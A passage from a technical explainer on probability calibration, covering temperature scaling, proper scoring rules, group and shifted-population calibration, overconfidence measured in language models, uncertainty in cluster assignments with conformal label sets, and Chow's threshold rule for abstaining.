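A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes the largest towards 1. With T = 2, the husky's 0.90 becomes 0.64. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled examples they did not use for training. For the 110-layer network, this one adjustment reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

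Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the formula for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. The paper also points out that fitting T on a small set of held-out examples can make overconfidence worse. If the classifier happens to get every example right, the best-fitting temperature is 0 and every score becomes 1.

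Dividing by a positive number keeps the raw scores in order, so the top answer for each case stays the same and so does accuracy. With two classes, the order of the cases stays the same too. If z is the gap between the two raw scores, the confidence score is

1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

which rises with z at any temperature. A case that ranked as surer than another before scaling still does afterwards, and AUROC does not change. Any threshold on the new scores accepts the same cases as some threshold on the old ones.

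With three or more classes, a few cases can change places when ranked by top score. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At T = 2 their top scores become 0.46 and 0.51, which reverses their order. The reordering uses only numbers the classifier had already computed, so it adds no information about either dog.

### "Healthy, 0.9"

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a program outputs "healthy, 0.9" for every patient without using any test results. Exactly 90% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. Every answer passes a threshold of 0.85, so the program never abstains. Among 1,000 patients, it labels all 100 who are ill as healthy.

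A second program uses a blood test. It gives "healthy, 0.99" to 800 of the patients, 792 of whom are healthy, and "healthy, 0.54" to the other 200, 108 of whom are healthy. This program is also perfectly calibrated. With the same threshold, it clears the first 800 patients, 8 of whom are ill, and abstains on the other 200, 92 of whom are ill.

Calibration by definition does not favour the second program. The first program's 0.9 is correct for the clinic as a whole, and a receptionist who knew the disease rate could have written it on every file. A patient who reads it as a finding about their own body has misunderstood it, even though the number is calibrated.

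### Proper scoring rules

Other measures do tell the two programs apart. A scoring rule gives a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest for the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If an answer really has a chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating p is

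q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. The logarithmic penalty used in training is also proper. ECE is not proper, because assigning the model's overall accuracy to every answer as its confidence brings ECE to zero.

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

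Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error measures miscalibration as the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of right answers at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers at each confidence level and the overall share. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right answers. In the clinic, both programs have a reliability error of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The first has a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is 0.09. The second has a resolution of 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36², or about 0.032, which lowers its score to about 0.058.

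Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured these parts for a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about short passages of text, and got about 81% right. The table compares its stated confidence with a probe trained on its internal numbers, and with a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. The last column gives the Brier score after Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but also adds an offset.

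| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The probe had the worst ECE before rescaling. Its scores were too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. Rescaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006 and that of the stated confidence to 0.02 or less, but it could not make the stated percentages any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Those percentages took only eight different values and stayed close to the model's overall accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch looked for a threshold above which 90% of answers were right. They found one for the probe that accepted 85.5% of all answers, but found none for stated confidence. A larger model might state more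 informative percentages. Even so, poor calibration is often easy to repair, while a score that separates right and wrong answers poorly (poor resolution) has to be replaced or supplemented with more information.

The Brier score can also mislead when used to compare models. Its uncertainty term depends on how many answers each model gets right, so a more accurate model can have a better Brier score even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

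### Calibration within groups

Suppose a quarter of the clinic's patients are over 60, and 25% of them have the disease, compared with 5% of the younger patients. The overall rate is still 10%, so "healthy, 0.9" is still calibrated for the clinic as a whole. But 0.9 is too high for the older patients, 75% of whom are healthy, and too low for the younger ones, 95% of whom are healthy.

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) uses a similar example to argue against ECE. An event happens to 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. A program that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and an average logarithmic penalty of 0.693. A program that gives the first group 0.6 and the second 0.4 is closer to the true rate for both groups and has a lower penalty, 0.632, but its ECE is higher, at 0.1.

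ECE can favour the worse of two programs even though it measures calibration correctly. The second program's scores of 0.6 are miscalibrated, because the event happens in 70% of those cases. That program is still better because it separates the two groups, and a simple rescaling could turn its 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.3. The groups can't be recovered from the first program's scores, which are all 0.5.

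Their own method looks for such groups automatically. It clusters cases by how the classifier processes them, for example by which features pushed each prediction up or down. It then fits a separate rescaling for each cluster, keeping each close to the rescaling that suits the whole dataset. For each case, it blends these rescalings according to how near the case is to each cluster. In a dataset on strokes, the method found four groups. One consisted mainly of people aged 60 to 78, of whom 14.9% had had a stroke, and another mainly of people aged 13 to 29, almost none of whom had had one.

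Lavi and colleagues tested the method on six datasets about subjects such as credit and hospital stays. Ordinary rescaling, with one formula for everybody, reduced the average logarithmic penalty from 0.376 to 0.300, and using a separate formula for each cluster reduced it to 0.298. The improvement over the best single formula appeared in all 36 comparisons but averaged only 0.49%, and ECE became 4.6% worse on average. The gain was probably small because the classifiers had already used age and the other features to give different people different scores. The clinic's program is an extreme case because it uses no information about the patient.

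A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a program to be calibrated within every group on a list drawn up in advance. A patient may be over 60, a non-smoker and a cyclist, and the disease rate may differ in each of those groups and in every combination of them. The list has to be limited because some possible groups contain only one person. The share of healthy people in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so only a program that was certain and right about everybody could be calibrated for all possible groups. Calibration within groups can bring a probability closer to the individual case, but the probability still describes how often something happens among similar people.

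### Calibration in a new population

If a specialist hospital where 40% of patients have the disease adopts the clinic's program, "healthy, 0.9" will be right only 60% of the time because the patients are different. Researchers call such a change in the data "distribution shift". The dog example had a milder shift, when a larger share of short-coated dogs lowered the score of the dog at 3 from 0.98 to 0.86.

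If only the proportions change, and someone knows the new ones, Bayes' rule can correct the scores. But other things often change too, such as the scanner or the way people phrase their questions. Rudner and Toner stress that a calibrated model is not mathematically guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

Alves and Vermeersch tested their probe in such conditions. On new questions from the collections used to train it, 95% of the answers that scored at least 0.5 were right. On 8,724 questions from six other collections, the figure fell to 88% at the same threshold, so the share of errors among accepted answers more than doubled. The language model answered fewer of these questions correctly overall (65% instead of 81%), and the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones less well (its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83). A stricter threshold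 could restore the 95%, but it accepted only about a fifth of the answers, and choosing it required knowing the correct answers to questions from the other collections.

A model can also be well calibrated on several tests but poorly calibrated on another. *Beveridge* (2026) presents a family of decision models with an ECE between 0.011 and 0.034 on most tests. One of them was overconfident about customer-support requests, which were outside its training but, unlike the cat on the dog website, had a right answer among the options. It gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 88.3% of those answers were right.

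### How well calibrated are language models?

Most recent tests of language models use stated confidence, and they usually find that it is too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. But the gap depended strongly on difficulty, and the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

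Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real probability from US life tables. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence changed less than accuracy as the question got harder, a pattern psychologists have also found in people. Any overall figure for overconfidence therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

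Calibration also varies a lot between models on the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 0.053, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 83% right against 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, but its ECE was slightly higher, at 0.086 against 0.069.

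Some of the questions were about facts that the models had no access to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually gave 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options. Their answers were correct more often than that, so they were underconfident on these questions.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on the stranger task in its title and found their stated confidence nearly useless. The correlation between confidence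 and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

The gap was even larger in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it would settle each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The probabilities averaged 0.62, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 0.5. The probabilities were still informative about which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, and two of the 42 it rated between 0.50 and 0.59. A mathematician could reasonably use these numbers to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate the model's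 chance of solving it.

### What post-training does

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues compared models before and after post-training in more than 650 experiments in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the confidence score.

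Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including very small ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic penalty used in training. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would lower the penalty, and training is good at finding such simple improvements. They prove part of this account and support the rest with experiments.

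Many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained further on example responses, both trained with the logarithmic penalty, were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also learned from pairs of responses with one preferred to the other, was much worse calibrated. This extra training rewarded preferred responses and did not use a proper scoring rule, so nothing in it kept the model's probabilities calibrated.

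Written reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. The explanation requires a model to predict, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer, which it usually can't do for a long calculation. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses gave a different one.

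These results concern agreement between responses, and post-training doesn't affect every score in the same way. In the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, which included many instruction-tuned models, agreement still followed accuracy closely. Some kinds of post-training may even make stated confidence better calibrated. In the life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

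### A claim that can turn out to be false

Despite these limits, confidence scores can be tested for calibration in a way that ordinary expressions of doubt cannot. If a doctor says "I'm fairly sure" a hundred times and is wrong twenty times, the doctor and a patient can disagree about whether the phrase was justified, with no clear way to settle it. If a program gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 each, about 90 should be right. If the scores were correct and the answers independent, 80 or fewer would be right only about once in 500 such sets. The 87 mathematical problems were a more decisive test. If the model's probabilities had been correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 1 in 10²⁴.

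The test needs enough cases, since a well-calibrated model could easily get only eight out of ten answers right at 0.9 confidence. Otherwise it is easy to run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right, and that most existing benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

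The second requirement is harder to meet when many answers would be acceptable, as with a summary or a letter. When a clustering program receives only coat lengths, nobody has supplied right answers to compare with its probabilities.

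## Checking cluster probabilities when no true labels exist

People usually use clustering because they have no labels, so they can't check the probabilities by counting right answers, as they can with a classifier. Researchers who develop clustering methods test them on data with known groups, as Semoglou and Pavlopoulos did with CAKE, but someone with new, unlabeled data can't run that test.

It is also unclear what would count as a right answer. As El Kolei and Marbac (2026) note in *Goodness-of-fit testing of the distribution of posterior classification probabilities*, the standard definition of a cluster in a mixture model is the set of points that came from the same component. Under that definition, a dog's true cluster depends on which of the model's bell curves produced it, so the term "true cluster" has no meaning until someone chooses a model. Labels from elsewhere may not provide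 a right answer either. If a program sensibly grouped dogs by coat length, a list of breeds would be a poor way to check its clusters.

### Whether there are groups, how many, and what shape

The 0.98 for the dog at 3 depends on the assumption that there are two bell-shaped groups. It doesn't account for uncertainty about whether there are groups at all, how many there are, or what shape they have.

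Suppose the coat lengths in some population are spread evenly from 0 to 4, with no gap anywhere. This is one group. A program told to fit two bell curves to a large sample would put their centres at about 1.04 and 2.96, with standard deviations of 0.64. Bayes' rule then gives

P(group 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.77(x − 2)))

A dog at 3 gets 0.99 for group 2, slightly more than the 0.98 it got when there really were two groups. About 77% of the dogs get at least 0.90 for one half or the other. But the halves aren't real groups. Dogs at 1.5 and 2.5 are put in different groups, each with a probability of 0.92, while dogs at 2.5 and 4, which are further apart, are put in the same group.

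Clustering the dogs again would not expose the mistake, because nearly every run would cut at 2, the natural place to divide them. If the program had two measurements per dog, and the points were spread evenly over a circular area, any line through the center would divide them equally well. Different samples would then produce different halves, and scores based on agreement between runs would drop.

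Statisticians have developed tests for whether clusters exist at all. *Inference for Clustering* (Hur, Nath and Allen, 2026) traces one line of this work to SigClust, a test from 2008. SigClust splits the data in two, measures how much of the total scatter remains within the halves, and checks whether a single Gaussian group would often give a figure that low. Splitting the evenly spread dogs leaves 25% of the scatter within the halves, compared with 36% for a Gaussian group. With enough dogs, the test would correctly reject a single Gaussian group, but it would be wrong to conclude that there were two groups.

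The number of groups matters just as much. If the program fits three bell curves to the same dogs, a dog at 2, which had a probability of 0.5 for each of the two original groups, gets more than 0.95 for a new middle group. El Kolei and Marbac point out that the theory behind the usual criteria for choosing the number of groups assumes that the true model is among the candidates. The candidate that scores best on such a criterion may still be a poor model.

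They also give an example in which only the assumed shape is wrong. Two equally large groups are centred on −1 and 1 and follow Student distributions with three degrees of freedom, which have much heavier tails than bell curves. A program models them as bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. It correctly puts the boundary at 0, so it picks the more probable group for every point. But at x = 3 it gives the group centred on 1 a probability of 0.998, when the correct figure is 0.88. At x = 10 it gives almost exactly 1. The correct figure there is 0.69, because the two heavy tails have similar heights that far out.

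### Error in the fitted parameters

Even if the number and shape of the groups are right, the program has to estimate their centres, widths and weights from a sample, and the usual assignment probabilities treat those estimates as exact. In the original coat example, the midpoint between the groups was 2, and a dog at 2.5 got a probability of 0.88 for the long-coated group. If a small sample had put the midpoint at 1.7 or 2.3, the same dog would have got 0.96 or 0.69.

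Denœux (2019), in *Calibrated model-based evidential clustering using bootstrapping*, measures this error with the bootstrap, a way of imitating fresh samples when only one is available. From a dataset of 300 points, the program draws 300 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and fits the mixture model again. It does this 1,000 times. Because cluster numbers are arbitrary and can change between fits, Denœux computes, for every pair of points x and y,

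P(same cluster) = Σₖ pₖ(x) pₖ(y)

where pₖ is the assignment probability for cluster k. For the dogs at 2.5 and 3 this comes to 0.87. The 1,000 fits give 1,000 values for each pair, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% confidence interval.

A dataset of 150 points has 11,175 pairs, which is too many intervals to read. Denœux condenses them into a few weights for each point, and each weight can go to one cluster or to a set of clusters. On a well-known dataset of 150 irises from three species, an ordinary mixture model put five *versicolor* flowers in the *virginica* cluster. For four of them, the new weight on "*versicolor* or *virginica*" was between 0.80 and 0.99. The fifth had a weight of 0.88 on *virginica* alone, so the method was fairly confident about that flower and wrong.

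Denœux tested the intervals on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. In one experiment the three clusters were ellipses of the same size, shape and orientation. When the fitted model assumed this, its 90% intervals contained the true probability 89% of the time and had an average width of 0.15. When the model assumed circles, the intervals were about as wide (0.16) but contained the true probability only 34% of the time. A model that let every ellipse differ also reached 89%, but its intervals had an average width of 0.37. Denœux therefore suggests leaning towards more complex models, although their wider intervals are less informative.

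In another dataset, which had skewed clusters, a Gaussian mixture put only 12 of 300 points in the wrong group, but 50.4% of its intervals contained the true probability. When the mixture used the correct family of cluster shapes, 93.2% did.

The bootstrap can't reveal a mistake that all 1,000 fits share. With a large sample of the evenly spread dogs, every fit would split them near 2, and the intervals would be narrow. Denœux notes that parameter error is often negligible in large datasets. More data does not remove an error in the assumed shape or number of clusters.

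### When there are many measurements

Bayesian clustering can also give probabilities for the number of clusters. It starts with a prior probability for every way of dividing the points into clusters and updates these using the data, so it can report, say, a 70% probability that there are three clusters. Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, proved that this method can fail badly when each point has a very large number of measured features. Their motivating case was gene activity in single cells, where researchers may measure thousands of genes in a modest number of cells.

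The theorem applies when the number of points is fixed and the number of features grows. It depends on the ratio of the data's probability when two clusters stay separate to its probability when they merge, each averaged over the possible parameters. If this ratio falls to zero for every merger, the probability that all the points form one cluster approaches 1. If instead it grows without limit, the probability that every point has its own cluster approaches 1. The limit is the same for any prior that gives every possible division of the points into clusters a nonzero probability.

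Chandra and colleagues then show that ordinary Gaussian models, with commonly used priors for their parameters, meet one condition or the other. If each cluster has its own covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the features and how they vary together, all the points end up in one cluster. With 1,000 features, each matrix has about 500,000 separate entries, and Bayesian averaging penalises that much flexibility. If all clusters share one matrix, every point ends up in its own cluster. Both results need only mild conditions on the data and hold whether the data contain two clear groups or none. They apply in the limit as the number of features grows, so they do not establish how many features are too many, but Chandra and colleagues conjecture from their proofs and simulations that the problem can appear quickly as features are added.

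Zhou, Gu and Dunson (2026) prove a similar result for yes-or-no data in *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles*. To see why it happens, suppose people answer a long questionnaire by tossing a fair coin for each question, so there is only one group. The model assumes that each group has an unknown probability of "yes" on each question, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, two members of the same group should agree on two thirds of the questions on average. The coin-tossers agree on only half, which the model counts as evidence that they belong to different groups.

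For two people, a particular matching pair of answers has a probability of 1/3 if they share a group and 1/4 if they do not. For a particular mismatched pair, the probabilities are 1/6 and 1/4. One match and one mismatch therefore favour separate groups by a factor of

(1/4 × 1/4) / (1/3 × 1/6) = 1.125

After 100 questions, half of them matching, the factor is about 360. After 1,000 it is about 4 × 10²⁵, and the program gives a probability of almost 1 to a division that does not exist. The result depends on the mismatch between the coin and the prior. If the true chances of "yes" varied evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the evidence would favour a single group.

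Both teams propose the same kind of remedy. They assume that a small, fixed number of hidden variables lies behind the many features, and they cluster those variables instead. They prove that, under certain conditions, the cluster probabilities approach the ones you would get by observing the hidden variables directly. Extra features then help, because they reveal the hidden variables more precisely. Both methods still have to assume a shape for the clusters of hidden variables.

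### Comparing the scores with the model's own predictions

A fitted mixture model also predicts how its assignment probabilities should be distributed. For the evenly spread dogs, the two fitted bell curves imply that 20% of dogs should score below 0.90 for both groups. The actual figure is 23%, because more dogs fall around 2 than the curves predict. This check needs no true labels, but with only 200 dogs, a gap of three percentage points could easily be chance.

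El Kolei and Marbac turned this idea into a formal test. They choose several functions of the assignment probabilities, such as the square of the first or the product of the first two. They average each function over the real data and over data simulated from the fitted model. If the model describes the probabilities correctly, the two averages should differ only by chance.

A test with only one function can miss a wrong cluster shape. In the paper's example with Student distributions, half of the points have a probability below 0.5 for the first group whether the shape is right or wrong. Two or more thresholds reveal the difference, so the test uses more functions as the sample grows.

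The fitted parameters come from the same data as the averages, which would distort an ordinary test. El Kolei and Marbac therefore divide the data into blocks and compute one discrepancy measure for each. With 1,600 points, their recommended settings give 9 blocks, 7 functions and about 2,500 simulated points. If the model is right, the nine measures behave like independent draws from a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which a standard test can check.

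The table shows how often the test rejected a Gaussian model in simulations with three clusters. The test should reject a correct model 5% of the time.

| Number of points | Model correct | Real tails somewhat heavier (6 degrees of freedom) | Real tails much heavier (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 67% | 80% |
| 800 | 5% | 13% | 57% |
| 3,200 | 4% | 9% | 91% |
| 6,400 | 5% | 11% | 99.6% |

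With 200 points, the test rejects a correct model a third of the time, so a rejection gives little reason to doubt the model. With 6,400 points, it still misses the moderately heavy tails about nine times out of ten, so passing is weak evidence against errors of that size.

On real data, the test has rejected some reasonable-looking models. El Kolei and Marbac clustered the 435 members of the US House of Representatives by their positions on 16 votes. A standard criterion selected four clusters, but the test rejected this model (p = 0.006). The model assumes that votes are independent within a cluster, but three votes concerning children (on disabled infants, religious groups in schools and education spending) were strongly related. The test also rejected a model with two Gaussian clusters for measurements of 15,892 blood cells.

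The test is designed not to detect some faults. If a second measurement has the same distribution in both groups, a model can get that distribution wrong and still give every point the right probability, and the test will not reject the model. This makes the test more relevant to clustering than a test of the whole dataset. But a rejection does not show whether the number of clusters, their shape or something else is wrong.

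Passing the test can't establish that the groups are real. The test uses only the measurements, so a single kind of dog whose coat lengths happened to follow the sum of two bell curves would pass just as two kinds would.

### Sets of labels

Hur and colleagues instead give each point a set of labels meant to contain the true one for 90% of new points. They adapt conformal prediction, which achieves this coverage for classifiers even when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

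Engineers train a classifier on some labelled cases and hold back others, say 99. For each held-back case, they rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities of the labels ranked above the true one. The total is 0 if the top label is right and close to 1 if the true label is near the bottom. They take the 90th smallest of the 99 totals as a limit. For a new case, they add up the probabilities ranked above each label and keep the labels whose totals do not exceed the limit.

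For the clear husky photograph, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the totals are 0, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. If the limit is 0.80, only "husky" stays. For a blurred photograph with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the totals are 0, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95, so two breeds stay. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the total for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

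Without true labels there are no such totals to rank. Treating each point's most probable cluster as its true label hides the uncertainty that the sets are meant to show. Suppose two equally large groups of dogs have coat lengths centred on 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the more probable group is right for 84% of the dogs. But the substitute labels switch from one group to the other at a coat length of 1, so a classifier can learn to reproduce them almost perfectly. Nearly all the totals are then 0, nearly every set contains one label, and the coverage is about 84% instead of 90%.

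Another shortcut is to add clusters, starting with the most probable, until their assignment probabilities total at least 90%. The sets are too small if the probabilities are too high, but even correct probabilities make the sets larger than necessary. For example, a dog with a 0.88 probability of belonging to one of two groups gets both labels and is certain to be covered, which raises average coverage above 90%.

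Hur and colleagues instead draw each label at random according to the assignment probabilities, so a dog halfway between two groups gets each label half the time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the data into two halves.
2. Cluster the first half, draw a label for each point, and train a classifier on these labels.
3. Cluster the second half separately and draw labels for it too.
4. Renumber the second set of clusters so that its labels agree with the classifier's answers as often as possible.
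5. Use the second half as the held-back cases and find the limit as before.

They prove a lower bound on the coverage, which in slightly simplified form is

coverage ≥ 0.90 − E − S/2

E is the average error in the assignment probabilities, summed over all the clusters at each point. S measures how much the labels as a whole would change if one data point were replaced by another. If there are two clusters and each probability is off by 0.05 on average, E is 0.10 and the 90% guarantee drops to 80% at best. Nobody can compute E without knowing the true probabilities. Hur and colleagues prove that both terms shrink to 0 in large samples when the mixture model is correct, so the 90% guarantee depends on the assumptions about the clusters' shape and number that were already in doubt.

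The simulations used three clusters with two features and five clusters with up to 50 features. With the correct mixture model and enough data, the random labels gave about 90% coverage. Using each point's most probable cluster gave too little coverage no matter how large the sample was, and adding up the probabilities generally gave larger sets than necessary.

They also tried fuzzy c-means, whose fuzzifier controls how evenly each point's membership is spread across the clusters. A fuzzifier of 1.4 gave too little coverage and 2.0 gave too much, while 1.7 worked fairly well. They could tell because they had simulated the data and knew the true labels.

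On real data, they clustered about 2,700 blood cells from a healthy donor by the activity of 2,000 genes. B cells and natural killer cells, which have distinctive marker genes, mostly received a single label. T cells, monocytes and dendritic cells tended to receive larger sets, which fits the biology, since different kinds of T cell share much of their gene activity. This makes the sets believable but does not measure their coverage.

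The results can depend heavily on the clustering method. In a dataset of stars grouped into eight clusters by chemical composition, fuzzy c-means gave mostly single labels in four clusters, while a Gaussian mixture did so in only one. Hur and colleagues consider the Gaussian mixture unsuitable for these data.

The method also requires the number of clusters in advance. For the blood cells, Hur and colleagues used seven, based on known cell types. They advise other users to choose the number with established methods, and leave the uncertainty in that choice to future work. If somebody asked for two clusters in a large sample of the evenly spread dogs, the randomly drawn label would match the more probable half for about 93% of them. The limit would then be 0, so every dog, even one at 2.05, would get a single label.

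## Abstaining below a threshold

To set a threshold, a system's operators have to weigh wrong answers against missing ones. Ruggieri and Pugnana credit a 1970 paper by Chow with a method for this that starts from the penalty for abstaining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the top answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of

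p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

and abstaining costs c. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the rule is

answer if p ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise abstain

The threshold depends only on c, the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs a clinic £200 and a specialist's opinion costs £20, then c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. With only two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a program with c above 0.5 never abstains.

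When some mistakes are worse than others, each answer needs its own confidence threshold. Suppose the loss is 1 for calling an ill patient healthy, 0.1 for calling a healthy patient ill, and 0.05 for abstaining. If the probability of illness is q, the expected loss is q for "healthy" and 0.1 × (1 − q) for "ill". The expected loss is lowest for "healthy" when q is below 0.05, for "ill" when q is above 0.5, and for abstaining in between. The program should therefore output "ill" when its confidence in that answer is 0.6 but abstain when its confidence in "healthy" is 0.9.

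### Coverage and error

Raising the threshold usually reduces both mistakes and coverage, which here means the share of cases the system answers. Suppose the dog website scores ten photographs and an expert then checks the breeds. Each row of the table shows the results of setting the threshold at that row's score. The expected costs are totals for all ten photographs and assume that the scores are the true probabilities.

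| Score | Answer | Coverage | Wrong share of answers given | Expected cost, c = 0.1 | Expected cost, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.91 | 2.71 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.84 | 2.44 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.79 | 2.19 |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 0% | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.81 | wrong | 60% | 17% | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% | 1.06 | 1.66 |
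| 0.66 | right | 80% | 13% | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 0.58 | wrong | 90% | 22% | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With c = 0.1, the expected loss is lowest when the website answers for the four photographs that score at least 0.9. With c = 0.3, it is lowest when the website answers for the seven that score at least 0.7. Each extra answer adds 1 − p expected mistakes and avoids the penalty c for abstaining, so answering stops being worthwhile when p falls below 1 − c, the threshold in Chow's rule. In a small sample, raising the threshold can also raise the error rate. Moving it from 0.66 to 0.81 removes two right answers and raises the error rate from 13% to 17%.

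People who can't say how bad an abstention is can instead set a limit on the error rate or the coverage. If the website's owners accept at most 15% wrong answers, the best threshold in this sample is 0.66, which gives a coverage of 80%. If they insist on answering at least 90% of the photographs, they have to accept an error rate of 22%. Engineers normally choose the threshold on labelled cases held back from training, because scores on the training cases may be misleadingly high. For a coverage of 80%, they take the score that 80% of the held-back cases exceed.

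In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used six language models to check scientific claims and answer biomedical questions. When the models had to answer everything, their accuracy differed only modestly. Withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate, even at moderate coverage.

### When the rule is optimal

No other rule can beat Chow's if its premises hold, because the rule picks whichever of answering and abstaining has the lower expected loss in each case, and the total expected loss is the sum over the cases. The source of the doubt doesn't matter, so if a model has a 0.7 chance of naming the right breed, answering has an expected loss of 0.3 whether the photograph is blurred or the training set had few dogs of that breed.

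One premise is that p is the true probability of being right, given everything the program received about the case. A calibrated score may not be that probability. The clinic's two programs were both calibrated, but their costs differ. With c = 0.1, the program that labelled everybody "healthy, 0.9" has a total cost of 100 whether it answers for all 1,000 patients and makes 100 mistakes or abstains on all of them. The program with the blood test makes 8 mistakes and abstains on 200 patients, so its total cost is 8 + 20 = 28.

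The rule can be worse than never answering if the score is miscalibrated. About 82% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with at least 90% confidence were right. All of these answers would pass a threshold of 0.9, and their average loss would be 0.18, compared with 0.10 for abstaining.

The rule also assumes that the right answer is on the list. For the cat on the dog website, the chance of being right is 0, however high the top score is.

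The remaining premise is that an abstention carries the same penalty c whatever the reason for it. This premise can be false even if every score is correct.

### One output for different reasons

Suppose a travel company's assistant knows its exact chance of being right. Five customers ask questions, and each time its best answer has a 0.6 chance:

- One asks when the museum in Cambridge opens, and could mean Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts. The assistant should ask which.
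- One asks about a village ferry, for which the assistant has a single old timetable. It should look for a newer one.
- One reports an error code that is not in the ticket machine's manual. The assistant should tell the engineers about it.
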